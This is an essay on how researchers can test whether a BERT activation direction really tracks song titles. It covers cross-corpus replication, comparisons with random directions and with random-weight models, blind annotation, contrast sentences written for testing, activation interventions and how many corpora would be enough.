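Another question site would be a weak test of the wider claim, because most of its sentences are questions too. Wikipedia is better, since it mentions many songs in statements. Novels would be a further test, although they name fewer songs. If a corpus contains almost no song titles, their absence from its top-ten list shows nothing, so the researcher should search for sentences that name songs and check those sentences' scores.

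The researcher can test whether song sentences outscore other sentences within each corpus, or put all the corpora on one scale and test whether song sentences from Wikipedia outscore ordinary questions from Quora. A direction can pass the first test and fail the second because each corpus has its own average score. In that case, a single cut-off for "song" would not work across corpora, and the researcher should say so.

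Checking a second corpus can eliminate many apparent patterns. Only about a third of the neuron-token pairs in which the token's frequency changed steadily in QQP showed the same steadiness in Bolukbasi and colleagues' Wikipedia sample. Adding QNLI removed more than half of the remaining pairs, even though QNLI also comes from Wikipedia, and adding novels removed more than half of those left.

Some of those losses are probably due to chance. A token had to occur at least 100 times in each corpus to be included, which could mean about 20 times in each of the five activation groups. With so few occurrences, a real trend can easily fail to rise or fall from each group to the next. A failed replication is therefore more convincing when the corpus has many relevant sentences.

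Labelling takes the most effort, since someone must confirm that "Angel" in a Wikipedia sentence is a song and not a film. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes guidelines that would require researchers to repeat their tests on cases unlike the original ones before calling a claim confirmed.

### Random comparisons

Random directions in BERT have readable themes about as often as neurons do, so the researcher should find out how well they rank song sentences. If k of B random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

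p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random directions does as well as the direction being tested, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this test and points out that such comparisons need no retraining and can reuse saved activations. They take so little work that a researcher can run them before labelling a second corpus.

The comparison with random directions has to repeat the search that found the direction. If the researcher chose the best of 768 neurons, comparing it with one random direction at a time is unfair, because about 38 of the 768 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by luck. A fair comparison draws 768 random directions, takes the best, and repeats this at least 20 times. The title of the paper refers to a similar problem in a 2009 study, where a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to photographs of people because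 the analysis did not correct for making many comparisons.

Another comparison replaces the model instead of the direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes that used BERT's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They did better than guessing in every layer, but the test above did not distinguish them in any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better than those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers.

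BERT may still have information about whether a review is positive, because words such as "terrible" are in the input and leave some trace even in a network with random weights. The word "song" would also leave a trace. If a copy of the model with random weights has an equally good song direction, training did not create it. Word-importance scores need a similar check. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* reports that they beat random scores even on classifiers with untrained final layers.

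### Annotators who don't know the source

Both annotators of BERT's sentences found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. On average, then, a single annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. A researcher who reads lists without a second annotator should expect a similar rate of false patterns.

Their standard was also fairly loose, since three sentences out of ten were enough for a pattern. The patterns in the neurons' lists covered 6.8 sentences on average. Individual annotators averaged anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set, so a study should use several annotators and give each both real and random sets.

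Those annotators knew which corpus they were reading, and this could influence what they looked for. Someone who knows that a set comes from Quora may expect Quora's usual subjects. Hiding the name of the corpus only partly helps, because ten questions about Indian examinations and American politics make the source fairly obvious.

It is better to have different people write the description and test it. One person writes "names a song" after reading the Quora list. Others then read sentences from several corpora in random order, without seeing scores or sources, and mark those that fit the description. The researcher compares their answers with the scores. This prevents anyone from stretching "names a song" to "has something to do with music" after seeing what scored high in Wikipedia. The method requires at least two more people and a description clear enough for them to apply.

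### Sentences written to break the claim

Real corpora rarely contain every combination a researcher needs. In QQP, song titles and questions about meaning may occur together so often that the researcher can't tell which one the direction tracks. To separate them, the researcher can write new sentences, some that mention the same songs in statements and others that ask the same questions about novels, with quotation marks around every title.

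| | Names a song | Names a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what it means | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Makes a statement | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Here, replacing a novel with a song adds only 0.2 to the score, while changing a statement into a question about meaning adds 3.5. The direction responds to the question frame, so the description "song titles" is wrong. If the statement about a song had scored 4.6 and the question about a novel 1.3, the scores would have supported that description. If only questions about songs had scored high, "questions about songs" would be a better description, because the direction would be responding to the combination.

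Huang and colleagues used sentences written for testing in this way to expose faulty descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. A language model can quickly produce hundreds of such sentences, but someone should check that they fit the intended categories. Their wording should also vary, because a hundred sentences built from five templates can amount to far fewer than a hundred independent examples, as with templated Quora questions. A sentence that nobody would naturally write may get an odd score for that reason alone, so the results should agree at least roughly with those from real text.

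### Changing the activation

None of these steps shows whether the model uses the direction. To test that, the researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. BERT's final CLS embedding is a poor place to do this because no later layer takes it as input. A direction in a middle layer of a model that generates text would be better.

Let h be the activation, v the direction (with length 1) and μ the average score along v. The researcher replaces h with

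h′ = h + (μ − h · v)v

The new activation, h′, has a score of exactly μ and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to v. The model then continues its computation from h′. Setting the score to its average is usually safer than setting it to zero, because a score of zero might never occur in the model.

To test whether a model uses a direction in its activations to recognise songs, a researcher can change the activations along that direction and measure the effect on an output. The researcher should choose the output in advance. It could be the model's classification of "Angel" as a song, a novel or a film, given a sentence that mentions the title. Suppose the change lowers the probability of "song" from 90% to 60% for songs and has little effect on novels and films, while equally large changes along random directions do almost nothing. That would be good evidence that the model uses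 the direction to recognise songs, at least in sentences like those tested. If the answers about novels also got worse, the direction would probably have a more general role.

Even a clear effect leaves other explanations open. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, discuss an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing the expected direction altered a model's behaviour as predicted. Activating another direction, at right angles to it in the same small part of the space, had the same effect, so the experiment could not show that the expected direction was responsible. For the song claim, the researcher should therefore also test directions chosen to resemble v in their effects, since random directions are unlikely to match its effect.

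A lack of effect is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off only A or only B changes nothing, but the output depends entirely on the two together. A language model may similarly have more than one way of recognising a song, so if removing one direction has no effect, that does not prove the model never uses it.

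Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind any causal claim and to test at least one of them. They examined ten papers on the inner workings of models and found no section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the people who classified those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so that finding is weak evidence about the full papers.

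Changing activations takes more work than the other steps, because it requires access to the model's internals and a separate run for each change. It makes sense to do it last, once the description has passed the other tests. The recommendations in this area come mostly from position papers, supported by small audits and a few experiments. Each step addresses a mistake that researchers have made or could easily make, but nobody seems to have measured how many false interpretations the whole sequence would catch.

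### When one domain is enough

If a tool only ever reads Quora questions, a direction that reliably picks out song questions there is useful, whatever it responds to in novels or other text. The tool's developer can skip the second corpus, and can also skip the intervention if the tool only reads the activation and never changes it.

The developer still has to remove copies and hold out templates, because new questions will come in new wordings. QQP is also not a representative sample of Quora, so the developer should test such a tool on a fresh sample of the questions it will receive.

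Joshi and colleagues attribute a more general form of the objection to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks and worry less about whether they have found the model's real concepts. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about another only if it depends on something the two tasks share, and they cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. Their reply is convincing when a developer plans to use the method elsewhere, but much less so when the tool stays on the site where the developer tested it.

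Exploratory work is another exception. A researcher who reads top-ten lists to get ideas doesn't need to run seven tests on each idea, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its demands. The tests become necessary when the researcher presents an idea as a finding.

### How many corpora would be enough

No number of corpora can prove that a direction responds to songs in all possible text. The next corpus might always be the exception. This is true, and the figures are discouraging even for a more modest claim. Suppose a researcher picks k corpora at random from some large collection, and the pattern holds in all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of corpora in the collection where it fails is at most

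1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If an interpretation holds in all four corpora tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 53%, so it could still fail in half of the collection. If it holds in all ten of ten corpora, the bound is 26%, and lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 corpora without a failure. The number of sentences doesn't affect the bound, because a million sentences from four corpora still come from only four sources.

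In practice, researchers use whatever corpora are at hand, so even these limits are optimistic. But they can improve on random selection by choosing corpora that test rival explanations. If the most likely rival is that the direction responds to questions, one corpus of statements is a better test than ten question sites. If the direction might respond to quotation marks, transcribed speech would be a good choice, since the transcribers may have left them out.

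The objection rules out a proof, but most uses of an interpretation don't require one. A researcher can write that in Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and novels, sentences that name a song score higher along the direction. Anyone who wants to apply this to chat messages or film scripts will then know to test it there first.
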